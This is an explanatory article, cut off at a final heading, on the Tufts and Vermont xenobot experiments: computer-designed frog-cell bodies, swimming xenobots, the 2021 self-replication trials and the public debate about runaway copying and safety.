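# Self-replicating xenobots: the 2021 frog-cell experiments of the Allen Discovery Center at Tufts and the public reaction

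## From walking frog cells to swimming xenobots with a one-bit memory, 2020 to March 2021

Xenobots are small clusters of living cells that move on their own in a dish of water. The cells come from embryos of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*, which gave xenobots their name. Each cluster is less than a millimetre wide and has no nerve cells. Biologists at Tufts University in Massachusetts and computer scientists at the University of Vermont presented the first xenobots in January 2020. The researchers also call them "reconfigurable organisms" in their papers.

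In November 2021 the same group reported that xenobots push loose frog cells into piles, and that some of these piles turn into new xenobots. *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce* (Brown, 2021) announced the result for the University of Vermont. Afterwards, members of the public were alarmed about machines that copy themselves, and scientists disagreed over whether "robot" and "self-replication" are the right words for what happened in the dish. The experiment grew out of two earlier papers, one on walking xenobots and one on swimming ones.

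### The team and the tissue

The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts studies how groups of cells build and repair bodies. Its director, the biologist Michael Levin, also has a post at Harvard's Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering. Levin told Craig in *Michael Levin*, an interview for the website IAI TV, that his group works on ways to communicate anatomical goals to groups of cells, so that they build whatever structure a doctor asks for. As part of that work, the group uses xenobots to test what frog cells build without their usual instructions.

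Douglas Blackiston, a biologist in Levin's laboratory, worked with the living tissue. Josh Bongard, a professor of computer science at Vermont, and his colleague Sam Kriegman ran the simulations. The 2020 paper, *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*, credits all four men with designing the research and writing it up, and Kriegman and Blackiston with carrying it out and analysing the data. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, funded the work through a programme on machines that keep learning. The other funders were the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group, which also funds the Center, and the National Science Foundation, which also supported the 2021 paper on swimming xenobots.

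The raw material for xenobots is the animal cap, the tissue at the top of an early frog embryo, which is a hollow ball of cells. Embryologists have cut out and studied this tissue for decades. In an intact embryo, signals from neighbouring tissue cause some of the cap's cells to become nerve or other tissue instead of skin. If a biologist cuts out the cap and leaves it alone in salt water, the cells don't receive those signals and become skin, though they are still able to become many other kinds of tissue. The piece rounds up into a ball, much as skin cells draw together after a wound, and within a few days some of the cells on its surface grow cilia, tiny hairs that beat.

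None of these steps requires a change to the frog's genes. Cilia on a tadpole's skin beat to spread mucus and sweep away pathogens. On a free-floating ball of cells, the same beating pushes against the water and moves the ball. Some biologists have therefore complained that xenobots are only animal caps.

### January 2020: designs from a computer, bodies by hand

The first xenobots used heart muscle to crawl along the bottom of a dish rather than swim, and a computer had calculated where the muscle should go.

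Kriegman and Bongard searched for designs with an evolutionary algorithm. Each design was a small body of cubes, and each cube stood for either passive skin or muscle that contracts and relaxes twice a second. The program started with random bodies and scored each one by how far it moved in ten seconds in a simulated physical world. It then replaced the poor performers with randomly altered copies of the better ones and repeated the process. The team ran this search 100 times from different starting populations to get many different designs.

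The program's early winning designs were useless because they leapt, whereas real lumps of frog tissue sink and stay in contact with the dish. Kriegman and colleagues had simulated the bodies on dry land with finely tuned muscle timing, and the bodies spent on average 47% of each cycle off the ground. The team then simulated them under water, with drag and buoyancy. They also made the timing of each muscle cube random, because Blackiston could choose where heart muscle went but could not control when each patch contracted. If a body travels whatever the timing, its movement must come from its shape and the placement of its muscle. After these changes, the simulated bodies touched the ground 93.3% of the time.

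Two filters then shortened the list. The first kept designs that still moved when the team scrambled their muscle timing further. The second removed designs that Blackiston could not build, because young frog tissue closes gaps narrower than 100 micrometres. It also removed designs that were more than half muscle, to leave room for other cell types in future and because muscle uses up the energy supply faster.

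Building the xenobots by hand was slow. Blackiston placed future heart tissue from one embryo between two animal caps from others and let the three layers heal together for an hour. He later carved the lump to follow the computer's design, using surgical forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick. Because the simulation left out cilia, the team had injected the embryos at the four-cell stage with messenger RNA, the short-lived copy of a gene from which a cell makes protein. The protein made from this RNA stops skin cells from growing cilia, so any movement had to come from muscle.

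For the main test, the team built six xenobots to a single design and filmed them in 27 runs of ten minutes each. They moved in the direction that the simulation had predicted. When the team turned both the simulated body and the living ones upside down, both travelled much less far. This was a good control, because turning them over should have made little difference if they had simply been drifting, or twitching as any lump of heart muscle would. But the test covered only one design, and it is evidence about direction more than speed. The paper's more ambitious design, a body with a pouch for carrying objects, worked only in simulation. Blackiston made a living version with the hole through its middle, but without muscle.

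Kriegman and colleagues also described a behavior they had not set as a goal for the algorithm. In a dish of small particles, moving xenobots gathered the particles together, both alone and in groups, in the simulation and in the living tissue.

### March 2021: swimming without muscle or sculpting

For their next paper, the group dropped the carving and the heart muscle, and kept the cilia they had previously worked to suppress. *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) appeared in *Science Robotics* on 31 March. Emma Lederer, a research technician at Tufts, was co-first author with Blackiston, and Simon Garnier joined the original four authors.

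The biologists removed clumps of future skin cells from frog embryos and left them in a dish. The clumps formed balls, which began to swim after about three days. No algorithm had designed these bodies and nobody had shaped them. Levin said in Quanta Magazine's *Cells Form Into ‘Xenobots’ on Their Own* that a midline appears on the ball, the cilia on its two sides beat in opposite directions like two banks of oars, and the ball takes off. It was not clear what determines the midline's position.

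The swimmers measure between a quarter and half a millimetre across. A University of Vermont release described them as faster than the muscle-driven xenobots of 2020. They swim in straight lines or circles, sometimes orbit a particle, turn corners in a maze without bumping into the walls, and pass through tubes about 0.6 millimetres wide. They last about ten days on the energy stores that the cells inherit from the egg. In a sugary medium they last for months, and Blackiston said in Science News' *Frog skin cells turned themselves into living machines* that the laboratory had kept some alive for more than four months. The well-fed ones change into odd forms, some like balloons, but they do not keep growing.

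Xenobots can also heal. When the team cut them along their full length to half their thickness, most of the wound closed within five minutes. Every injured xenobot became round again and resumed swimming. Tadpole skin also heals, so this ability is unsurprising, but the xenobot cells restored a ball shape that is not part of any stage of a frog's normal life.

Scientists in and outside the group disagreed about how much this showed. Levin argued that cells can make something like decisions, and that the genome lets them build a range of bodies, of which the frog is only one. Christoph Adami, a microbiologist at Michigan State University, told Quanta Magazine that the cilia might be an automatic response to the mechanical forces on a loose clump of cells, and that finding out would take more work, perhaps on changes in gene activity. Ricard Solé, who studies complex systems at Pompeu Fabra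 University in Spain, was impressed by the experiments but suspected that other laboratories had come across similar things and taken them for mistakes.

Some of the work Adami had in mind came four years later. Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality in cells freed*, compared gene activity in unsculpted xenobots with that in frog embryos of the same age. It varied far more among xenobots than among embryos, which they interpreted as a sign that the cells explore more possibilities. The loss of the embryo's signals could also explain this, since those signals keep cells on a common schedule and cells that no longer receive them become less alike. So the same genome does behave differently outside the embryo, but Levin's stronger claim about decisions does not follow.

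While Blackiston and Lederer grew swimmers at Tufts, the Vermont group simulated swarms of them sweeping scattered particles into large piles. Bongard and Kriegman ran their evolutionary algorithm on a supercomputer cluster, through hundreds of thousands of simulated conditions, to find the bodies that did this best as a group. Bongard used a computer because, in his view, people can state the task but have no good intuition about what a successful swarm looks like. The real swarms swept up grains of iron oxide and made larger piles than the 2020 xenobots had. Their members were still the plain balls that the cells form by themselves. The simulations suggested better designs that might be built later.

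### A memory of one bit

The part of the 2021 paper that drew the grandest description was the memory. It works like this.

1. Before cutting out any tissue, the biologists inject the embryo's cells with messenger RNA for a protein called EosFP. The injection leaves the frog's DNA as it was.
2. The cells read the RNA and make the protein, so the xenobot that later forms from them is full of it. Under a fluorescence microscope EosFP glows green.
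3. Light with a wavelength of 390 nanometres, at the violet edge of what people can see, alters the protein so that it glows red instead. The change is permanent.
4. The experimenter later puts the xenobot under the microscope. Red means that it has met the light, and green means that it has not.

The team tried this with ten xenobots on a surface where a 390-nanometre beam lit a single spot. After two hours of swimming, seven were still green and three glowed red, evidently because they had passed through the beam. Each xenobot stored one bit, which showed whether it had entered the beam but not when or by what route.

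Like a film badge that shows whether a hospital worker has been exposed to X-rays, a xenobot keeps a record that someone else has to read. Nothing connects the colour of EosFP to the cilia, so a red xenobot is no more likely than a green one to avoid or seek the beam. The University of Vermont introduced the feature by saying that robots record information and use it to modify their actions, but the 2021 xenobots only recorded it. In the same release, the university said that further engineering might enable xenobots to change their behaviour in response to a stimulus. Blackiston and colleagues were more careful in their abstract, calling the result a proof of principle for "a writable molecular memory". Such a recorder could work well for logging exposure to a pollutant, the use the team had in mind.

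In a 2026 preprint from Levin's laboratory, "memory" means something quite different. Cowing (2026) reproduced the abstract in *Behavioral, Physiological, and Transcriptional Mechanisms of Memory in a Synthetic Living Construct*, and the Levin Lab credits the preprint to Pai, Traer, Sperry, Zeng and Levin. They used "basal" xenobots, balls of embryonic skin that nobody had carved or engineered, and added no recording protein. They briefly exposed the xenobots to either an extract of frog embryo cells or ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells, and then looked for traces of the exposure.

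Both stimuli changed the xenobots' swimming paths and the currents they stirred up, although their cilia beat as before. Each stimulus also caused distinct, long-lasting changes in the cells' gene activity and physiology, and the patterns of calcium signalling across the xenobots changed as well. In 2021 Levin had told Quanta Magazine that if someone pinches one xenobot in a row of three, it gives off a pulse of calcium and the other two show one within seconds.

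These traces are in the cells' own workings, and movement changed along with them, so the preprint comes much closer than the EosFP test to what people ordinarily mean by memory. The observations of movement and flow come from small samples, four for the extract and five for ATP, which is not many if xenobots differ in behaviour as much as Pai and colleagues found they do in gene activity. Whether to call the result memory is also open to question, since a scar outlasts the injury and varies with the kind of injury, yet few people would say that skin remembers a burn. The case for memory would be a good deal stronger if a xenobot that had been exposed to ATP once responded differently to a second exposure. The preprint presents its data as a foundation for studying how such cell groups store information.

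### From piles of particles to copies

The next experiment built on the xenobots' tendency to sweep loose particles together. The 2020 xenobots did this, and the 2021 ones did it faster, though neither kind had a sensor or a nervous system to direct them. A round body swimming in a crowded dish pushes whatever it meets, and some of it ends up in piles.

A pile of iron oxide stays a pile, but Blackiston knew from his own experiments that loose frog cells can join together. To make some of the 2020 xenobots, he had shaken animal caps apart into single cells and pooled them in a small well, and a day later the cells had formed a ball. So a xenobot placed among loose frog cells might push together a pile that sticks together, rounds up, grows cilia and swims away.

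Kinematic self-replication means making copies by moving and assembling material from the surroundings, without growing and dividing. A robot arm that built a second working arm from parts on a bench would qualify, but a bacterium does not, because it reproduces by growing and splitting in two. In March 2021 the team was still telling the public that xenobots could not reproduce, which was true in the ordinary biological sense, since they contain no eggs or sperm and do not split. Nobody had yet reported what xenobots would do in a dish full of loose frog cells.

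## The November 2021 experiment: how xenobots built new xenobots

The team first tried this with plain round xenobots. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) reported in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* that these built new xenobots without help from a computer. Afterwards, the team used artificial intelligence, in the form of an evolutionary algorithm, only to choose a better shape for the first parents.

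### Twenty hours of pushing

The parents, which the paper calls progenitors, were spheres of about 3,000 cells, each grown from the animal cap of a single embryo, as in the swimming experiments of March 2021. They were five to six days old, about halfway through their lives, when their swimming speed is fairly uniform.

The loose cells, or feedstock, came from the same tissue. The team cut the animal caps from 30 embryos and soaked them for five minutes in a solution without calcium or magnesium, which separates the cells. The dark outer layer does not separate in this solution, so they peeled it off with forceps and threw it away. They broke up the rest with the flow from a pipette and released the cells into a 60-millimetre-wide dish of salt water. About 60,000 stem cells settled on the bottom. Their density depended on the speed and angle of the pipette, so the team measured it by counting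 cells in images of five random spots.

After two minutes the experimenters placed 12 progenitor xenobots in the middle of the dish and left them for 20 hours at 20 °C. They didn't move the dish, and they kept the lamps off because the heat had caused mild currents in the water. The xenobots swam around and pushed cells together by chance, since they had no known mechanism connecting sensation to movement, as Kriegman wrote in *Biological Robots* (2022). In about five days, a pile of at least 50 cells can tighten into a ball, grow cilia and start to swim.

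After the 20 hours, the experimenters measured the new balls, put the progenitors back in their old dishes and moved the offspring to a clean one, washing away any remaining loose cells. Five or six days later they checked that the offspring could swim, picked the 12 largest and placed them among fresh loose cells for the next round. The replication therefore depended on people, who supplied the cells for every round and selected the largest parents for every round after the first.

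Since frog cells are sticky, piles might have formed with no xenobots in the dish. The team checked this by leaving loose cells alone at every density they tested, and no offspring formed. This is good evidence that xenobots are necessary, but weaker evidence about whether they gather cells by pushing them or by stirring up currents with their cilia, because the dishes without xenobots lacked both. Gently stirring loose cells with a machine would help to distinguish the two effects.

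The team ran five independent trials with spherical progenitors, at densities from 25 to 150 loose cells per square millimetre. Four trials stopped after one generation of offspring, and the fifth, in the most crowded dish, reached two. Each generation had fewer and smaller offspring than the last, until the new balls were too small to become swimmers. Tripling the density from 50 to 150 hardly increased the size of the spheres' offspring.

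### A search for better parents

Larger offspring seemed to keep the process going for longer, so the team looked for parents that would build larger piles. Testing shapes in living tissue would have been slow, because each round took a week and required regular water changes to prevent contamination. Kriegman and Bongard instead adapted their existing method for searching in simulation.

Each run of the evolutionary algorithm began with 16 random shapes built from small elastic cubes, or voxels. The program put nine copies of a shape in a simulated dish with 1,262 loose cells, each a single sticky voxel. It let them move at random for three seconds of simulated time, then removed the nine parents and the small piles, turned any large piles into swimmers, and topped up the loose cells. It repeated these steps until no pile was large enough to become a swimmer.

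The score for each shape was

f = s/p + g

where g is the number of generations completed, s is the number of voxels in the largest pile at the end of the last round, and p is the size a pile must exceed to become an offspring, which the team set at 108 voxels. Suppose that nine progenitors gather a largest pile of 80 voxels. They have completed no generation, so f = 80/108 + 0, or about 0.74. A swarm with a largest pile of 40 voxels would score 0.37. Neither has replicated, and a simple count of generations would give both of them zero, but the fraction lets the program favour the one that came closer.

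After scoring the 16 shapes, the program made a randomly altered copy of each, added one entirely new shape and scored the additions. It then compared the 33 shapes in pairs and deleted a shape if its rival scored higher and came from a younger line of descent. The age rule kept older, more refined shapes from eliminating new ones before they had time to improve. When 16 shapes remained, the cycle started again. The program ran for 48 hours on eight graphics processors.

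In one run, the most successful line began with a sphere whose piles reached 74% of the threshold, as in the example above. A descendant shaped like a ring completed one generation, and its single offspring got 51% of the way to another, for a score of 1.51. A later descendant, the semitorus, was a ring with a gap in it, like a C or Pac-Man, and it completed two generations. Loose cells enter through its narrow mouth, and the body carries them along and packs them together.

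The team got 49 shapes from 49 such runs. In simulation, these shapes built larger offspring and lasted more rounds than spheres did (P < 0.0001 for both). Many were variants of the semitorus. However, the simulated threshold was very strict. A pile had to reach two-thirds of the size of a simulated sphere, whereas the real threshold of 50 cells is a sixtieth of a 3,000-cell progenitor. Kriegman and colleagues chose a strict threshold so that few random shapes would succeed and to compensate for errors elsewhere in the model. This makes the simulation more useful for ranking shapes than for predicting how many generations a real one will produce.

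In further simulations, the algorithm changed the surroundings instead of the parents, arranging low walls on the floor of the dish so that ordinary spheres replicated for more rounds. It also found bodies with raised undersides that could replicate in a dish too cluttered for spheres. The paper reports no tests of either design with living cells.

The semitorus was among the best shapes, and Blackiston could make it. He squashed the young spheres and then cut them to shape, as Tufts Now reported in *In a First, Scientists Create Tiny Multicellular Organisms That Can Replicate* (2021). He pressed each sphere for three hours into a flat disc, which was less likely to roll over during surgery. A day later he carved the disc with a hot wire and forceps, and within an hour it had healed into a shape that it kept for life. Everything else stayed the same as for the spheres. Blackiston told EMBS,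 the website of an engineering society for medicine and biology, that the AI worked with "those exact same starting conditions" and created shapes that piled cells better.

### What eight trials can show

The team completed three trials with semitori. Together with the five trials of spheres, these are all the living evidence for the designed shape.

| First parents | Trials | Loose cells per mm² | Generations in each trial | Mean |
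|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spheres | 5 | 25 to 150 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 |
| Semitori | 3 | 61 to 91 | 2, 3, 4 | 3.0 |

A fungal infection ended the first semitorus trial after two generations because the infected xenobots could no longer swim properly. The team took extra precautions in the other two trials, which reached three and four generations. Four is the highest number in the paper, although Blackiston told EMBS "four or five".

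Kriegman and colleagues wrote that the semitori increased the number of rounds by 250%. But the semitori averaged 3 rounds and the spheres 1.2, which is 250% of the spheres' number and therefore an increase of 150%. The paper also reports a 149% increase in the diameter of the offspring, which is probably the same mistake. The main text does not give the average diameters, so the figure cannot be checked directly. If it is also a ratio, the semitori's offspring were about one and a half times as wide as the spheres' offspring, rather than two and a half times. That would still be a big difference, since a ball one and a half times as wide has more than three times the volume.

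Both differences were statistically significant by the usual standard, a P value below 0.05, with values of 0.037 for diameter and 0.019 for generations. The P value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the parents' shape had no effect.

The second figure is easy to check by hand because there were so few trials. Eight results can be divided into a group of three and a group of five in 56 ways. The semitori got the best possible group, 2, 3 and 4, and two of the 56 divisions produce it because two trials had a result of 2. Two in 56 is 0.036. The published 0.019 matches an approximation that works better for larger samples. The result is significant either way, but only narrowly. If the infected trial had stopped one generation earlier, the same count would have given six in 56, or 0.11.

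The comparison of diameters has another weakness. The team first divided each diameter by the density of loose cells in its dish. This correction would be fair if offspring grew in proportion to density, but the team's data on spheres show almost no such growth. Dividing by density therefore makes offspring look too small in crowded dishes and too large in sparse ones. The sphere trials included both kinds of dish, so it is hard to tell which shape benefited.

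Still, the semitorus probably does help. The simulation had selected it in advance, and two of the three semitorus trials lasted longer than the best sphere trial, even though they had fewer loose cells to work with. Across all eight trials, the size of the first offspring also correlated closely with the number of generations (a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match), though part of that correlation is just the same difference between the two shapes. Measuring how much the semitorus helps would take many more trials.

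### Round children of C-shaped parents

Loose frog cells round up when they stick together, so the offspring were spheres whatever the shape of their parents. In the trial that reached four generations, semitori therefore built only the first, and ordinary spheres built the other three. According to the team, the spheres could do this because they had started out larger than the offspring of spheres usually do. The algorithm's design gave the process an early advantage, which faded as each generation came out smaller.

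Kriegman hoped to change this. He told Dezeen, in *Living robots evolve to procreate in “astounding” scientific breakthrough*, that future work would look at changing how the cells stick together, so that parents could form offspring with "complementary shapes". If a semitorus could produce another semitorus, the advantage might last beyond the first generation.

### The forecast of 5,024 lights

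The last part of the paper uses only simulations to forecast what replicating xenobots might be good for. The idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who described a machine that could build both copies of itself and other useful machines. If the copies also work, the benefits of a small effort to build the first machine could grow at an increasing rate.

Kriegman and colleagues chose repairing tiny electrical circuits as the useful work. They placed simulated semitori in a dish with two power sources, four lights, loose sticky wires and loose cells. The swarm moved at random, pushing cells together into offspring and sometimes knocking a wire into place, which turned on a light. After 17.5 simulated seconds, the program discarded the parents and divided the offspring between two new dishes, each with another unfinished circuit and more cells. If there was only one offspring,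 it went into a single new dish, and if there were none, that branch ended.

After 50 rounds of splitting, the swarms had switched on 5,024 lights. The total followed the curve 2.7x² − 43x + 182.4, where x is the number of rounds. This growth is quadratic, although the paper's section on it is headed "Exponential Utility". If growth had been exponential, with every dish seeding two more, there would have been more than 500 trillion dishes by the fiftieth round.

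A swarm with quadratic growth eventually overtakes any fixed number of ordinary robots, because they switch on the same number of lights in every round. In the paper's comparison, one robot arm switches on all four lights in a dish each round, so it would reach 200 lights after 50 rounds. About 25 such arms would have kept up with the swarm over that period, and the swarm would have pulled ahead only later.

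For that to happen, the supplies of loose cells and unfinished circuits have to keep growing too. Kriegman and colleagues point out that a female frog can lay thousands of eggs a day, that each embryo contains about 3,000 usable cells, and that frogs themselves multiply. But much of the growth then comes from breeding frogs and taking apart their embryos, work that the simulation leaves out. The simulated lines also continued for 50 rounds, while no living line lasted beyond four generations. The team acknowledged that real swarms might not achieve quadratic growth. Kriegman said in a radio interview carried by Connecticut Public (2021) that "this is not a useful technology yet".

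### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, no laboratory appears to have published a repetition of the experiment with living cells. Nor does anyone, including the original team, appear to have extended it past four generations or produced offspring with a designed shape. The 2021 paper is the only one on replication in the Levin Lab's list of *Peer-Reviewed Papers*, whose newest entries on synthetic bodies date from 2024. The team put its software online under the heading *Reproduce our work* and described how it built the xenobots in the paper and its supplement, so secrecy is not the reason. Repeating the experiment does require frog embryos, a week for each generation and, to make semitori, someone skilled at microsurgery. Even so, five years is a long time for such a striking result to rest on eight trials by one group.

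Researchers have also studied how to control xenobots and their relatives, and what they respond to. Pai and colleagues found that vibration makes xenobots swim faster and straighter while it lasts. *Engineered Living Systems With Self‐Organizing Neural Networks* describes putting the precursors of nerve cells inside an animal cap before it closes into a ball, which gives the resulting swimmer a simple nervous system. In work on *AggreBots*, researchers guide how tissue joins to configure other biobots that move with cilia.

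Blackiston, Levin and Bongard were still working on xenobots in October 2026. In *Toward Controlling Biology with Language* (Le, Blackiston and colleagues, 2026), they and Nam Le of the University of Vermont analysed old recordings of xenobots that had received a single electrical pulse. Of the 19 moving xenobots that received a pulse of more than 220 seconds, 17 stopped within ten minutes, while none of the 22 that received 30 seconds or less did. The team ran no new experiments, and the recordings include no xenobots without a pulse for comparison. A way to stop xenobots on command might be useful in a replication experiment, but this study did not involve one.

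The closest thing to a successor to the xenobots uses no living cells. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites the xenobot result and describes robots at Columbia University made from identical modules, each with its own motors, battery, magnets and small computer. A person steers the parent robot from one spare module to the next until it has collected as many as it is made of. The collected modules fold into a second robot, which then breaks away.

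This is kinematic self-replication too. The Columbia copies have the same shape as their parents, unlike the offspring of semitorus xenobots. Xenobots, however, build without anyone steering them, and their offspring have built offspring of their own. Zhang and colleagues report one success each with a three-module and a five-module robot, and they have not yet tested whether a copy can build another.

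## Headlines, fears of runaway copying and the researchers' answers on safety

None of the trials with living cells went past four generations, and the experimenters supplied the loose cells for every round. Both facts are in the paper, but they got less attention as the news passed from the scientists to university press offices, then reporters, then people who read only a headline.

### From four generations to "again and again"

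The paper's claims about replication are fairly modest. In the abstract, Kriegman and colleagues wrote that their computer-designed shapes "postpone loss of replicative ability", which implies that the ability eventually runs out. The University of Vermont (2021), however, said in its press release that the offspring could make further copies, "Again and again." Later in the release, Kriegman gave the correct count of generations, from children to great-great-grandchildren, and said how hard it was to keep the system reproducing.

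Tufts Now raised the number to "at least five generations" of round xenobots, perhaps by counting the Pac-Man-shaped parents as a generation. The article also said that having xenobots make "hundreds or thousands of copies of themselves" would change the prospects for medical uses. Readers could easily mistake this hope for a result. In the experiment, each round began with 12 parents, and the offspring became fewer and smaller every time.

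In *World's first living robots can now reproduce, scientists say*, Hunt wrote for CNN that the round xenobots replicated rarely and only in specific circumstances. She did not mention the limit of four generations, or that people had put the loose cells in the dish. Her headline was similar to the University of Vermont's, which also described living robots that "can reproduce". The scientists had tried to avoid the word "reproduce". Bongard told Grow by Ginkgo (2022), a magazine from the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, that they used "replication" in the paper because it was a little less controversial.

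The safety message also changed as it was retold. The University of Vermont gave three separate assurances: the xenobots were confined to a laboratory, people could easily extinguish them, and federal, state and institutional ethics experts had vetted them. In Hunt's version, they were easily extinguished "as they are biodegradable and regulated by ethics experts", but neither biodegradability nor regulation would help anyone extinguish them.

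In Pioneer Works' *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, Claire Evans described how the research reached Twitter. A press release simplified the paper, an article used the meatiest parts of the release, a headline promoted the article, and people on Twitter joked about the headline. Even her careful article gives three generations for ordinary xenobots and five for the sculpted ones, while the paper gives two and four.

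### Jokes, excitement and grey goo

The University of Vermont later listed some of the coverage, including USA Today, the Washington Post, the Guardian and outlets in Turkey and Indonesia, and counted hundreds more. The American Cornerstone Institute, a conservative US think tank, was therefore wrong to complain in *Navigating science's moral future* that only scientific publications and the podcaster Joe Rogan had paid much attention to the "shocking and concerning" news. Articles and posts don't show how many people were worried, which would take an opinion survey to measure.

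Some of the coverage was excited, such as Dezeen's headline about robots that "evolve to procreate". Science News had a calmer headline, *Tiny living machines called xenobots can create copies of themselves* (2021). Many people joked. On 1 December, Benjamin (2021) asked Blackiston in the Dazed article *OK, what's up with these self-replicating 'living robots'?* whether the robots had sexual preferences and would take over the world. In the Scanalyst forum thread *AI-Designed "Xenobots" Can Reproduce*, one member was relieved that nobody had named them "xenomorphs", after the monsters in the *Alien* films. Another was more bothered by the hype, and by how quickly the talk had moved from hours of microsurgery to cleaning the oceans.

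Others thought of grey goo, the term the engineer Eric Drexler used in 1986 for a scenario in which tiny machines copy themselves until they have turned their surroundings into more machines. By 30 November someone had shared the CNN story on the blog site Dagblog, in a post with the same title (2021). The poster found it disconcerting that the makers of a possible forerunner of grey goo were "surprised" by what it did.

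Kritz (2021), a Manila Times columnist, gave the most detailed version of the runaway-copying fear in *First the coronavirus, next... 'Gray Goo?'*, published on 5 December. He imagined a kilogram of xenobots that doubled every hour while eating an oil spill and then everything else. After two days there would be 281.5 billion tons of them. That figure is correct, but he then wrote that they would outweigh the Earth "within another few hours", when it would take about 34 hours. Kritz admitted that this was science fiction and that real runaway xenobots would behave more like a crop infestation or a pandemic. He also found it ironic to hear about ethics experts from a project with military funding from DARPA.

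The neurologist Steven Novella had already answered the grey goo worry on 30 November. In The NESS's *Self-Replicating Xenobots* (2021), he wrote that xenobots are fragile, need a supply of particular stem cells, and would die in the wild. Yet he too repeated the exaggerated claim that the Pac-Man design kept replicating for "many generations".

### What the team had said before

Levin, Bongard and the Harvard ethicist Jeantine Lunshof had written about the dangers in November 2020, a year before these headlines. They listed four limits of the xenobots that then existed: they could not reproduce, were difficult to make in quantity, lived for less than 14 days and were fully biodegradable. The three expected later versions to live longer and thought these would need a reliable kill switch. They warned that versions able to multiply would enter food chains and ecosystems unprepared for them,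 and that malicious efforts might be very hard to detect. They still put the risk far below that of viruses and bacteria, which are already good at reproducing in the wild.

They also saw an "AI control problem" in how a computer scores designs, because the computer may solve a problem in a way its users did not want. The leaping bodies from the first xenobot project are a harmless example. The advice in 2020 was to make small changes under controlled conditions and watch closely for anything unexpected.

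The first of the four limits, that xenobots could not reproduce, stood for about a year. The team repeated it to the public in March 2021, but by the end of November both universities had announced that xenobots could reproduce. The earlier statement was true in the ordinary biological sense, but people who had taken it to mean that xenobots would not multiply had some reason to be wary of further assurances.

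The writer on Dagblog was probably wrong to think that the behaviour had caught the scientists off guard, since they were looking for it. Bongard explained in Science Friday's *Diving Into The Strange World Of Xenobots* (2021) that the team had replaced pellets with loose skin cells to see what would happen. Blackiston said in BBC Science Focus' *An AI created robots out of living tissue* that he knew it would work if he could get the conditions right. The Vermont release's description of the scientists as "stunned" seems exaggerated, though Levin did tell CNN that he was astounded.

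### Could xenobots overrun a pond?

The researchers' main answer to the fear of runaway copying was that xenobots need loose frog cells to copy themselves. Blackiston told Benjamin there was no need to worry unless such cells were floating in a waterway "in very high concentrations". He added that frogs shed living cells with their skin and that these do not pose a risk. The comparison is rough because shed skin differs from embryonic tissue, but the main point is sound.

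Grey goo would turn almost any material into more grey goo. Xenobots can't do this, and Kritz's could never have eaten an oil spill, because xenobots don't make living matter. They gather cells that a frog embryo has already made, so a dish holds no more frog tissue at the end of a round than at the start.

Ten rounds of runaway copying would need tens of thousands of embryos. Suppose the xenobots in one dish produced enough offspring to stock two dishes, and the number of dishes kept doubling. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 dishes, each needing about 60,000 loose cells, or 61 million in total. At 3,000 usable cells per embryo, the last round alone would take some 20,000 embryos, and all the rounds together about 41,000. The real number would probably be higher, because the team pooled 30 embryos to make a suspension of cells, while this calculation assumes 20 per dish. After more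 than two months of work, the dishes would hold about 12,000 parent xenobots, each half a millimetre across, which together would fill roughly a quarter of a teaspoon.

Frogs lay plenty of eggs, so the obstacle to runaway copying would be labour. Someone has to take each embryo apart by hand to get its cells, and this doesn't happen in a pond, so an accidental outbreak is nearly impossible. A laboratory with enough frogs and staff could make a great many xenobots on purpose, but it could also stop at any time. This argument would fail for a xenobot that could grow new cells or take them from living animals, but nobody has reported one.

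### Short lives, fresh water and food

The other reassurances are weaker. Falk Tauber, who works on technology inspired by biology at the University of Freiburg, told BBC Science Focus that xenobots "could not 'live' in the outside world", and Novella thought so too. But according to the team, the swimming xenobots tolerate fresh and brackish water from 4 to 26 °C. Many ponds meet those conditions, so an escaped xenobot might well swim around for a while.

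A xenobot would probably not last long in a pond. In the laboratory, the team keeps xenobots in dishes with an antibiotic and changes the water three times a week, but a fungus still ended one of the eight replication trials. A pond has plenty of fungi, as well as animals that would eat a half-millimetre ball of frog cells. The team has not reported putting xenobots in a pond, so this evidence is indirect, but it supports Tauber's conclusion better than the water itself does.

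Evans wrote that all xenobots die within two weeks if left alone. Well-fed xenobots, however, live for months. Levin told Grow by Ginkgo that he did not know whether replication could continue indefinitely, but he thought the xenobots might be running out of energy and that with food they might "make bigger piles in perpetuity". Bongard was less hopeful about adding more loose cells, which had helped a bit but with diminishing returns.

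Levin's idea is plausible, but the team has published no test of it. Bongard had told the Guardian, in a remark repeated in Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Unveiled the World’s First Living Robots Last Year*, that the children of round xenobots were "too small and weak to make grandchildren". Food might strengthen the weak ones and help parents build larger children. Xenobots would still need loose cells to replicate, so even one that lived for years could not multiply in a pond. An escaped xenobot with food might survive longer, though, and do more in that time.

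Biodegradability has almost no bearing on whether xenobots could multiply out of control. A biodegradable body breaks down after death, which is a real advantage over a plastic robot, but this does not limit how many offspring a xenobot produces before it dies, just as it does not for locusts.

Laboratory confinement is a good safeguard, but many of the uses that the team proposes would end it, so the promise that xenobots are "entirely contained" doesn't cover them. In the Vermont press release, Bongard spoke of living machines that pull microplastics out of waterways, and Blackiston suggested to Benjamin a sensor released into a river to record pollution. For such uses the team wants guidance systems, which Tufts Now described as sensors that could draw xenobots back to a collection point when their work is done. Levin, Bongard and Lunshof had said that release into the environment would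 require considering lifespan, reproduction and effects on other organisms.

Blackiston's comparison with a skin biopsy doesn't help much either. He told EMBS that a small biopsy contains more types of cell than any xenobot, that nobody worries about a biopsy taking over the world, and that there is "no conceivable risk". But the number of cell types is a poor measure of danger, since even a single-celled bacterium can be dangerous. He made a stronger argument in Nautilus' *The Uncanny Valley of Xenobots* (2022), where he called the experiment "a really contrived, petri dish system" and distinguished it from invasive species and genetically modified organisms.

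### What the approvals covered

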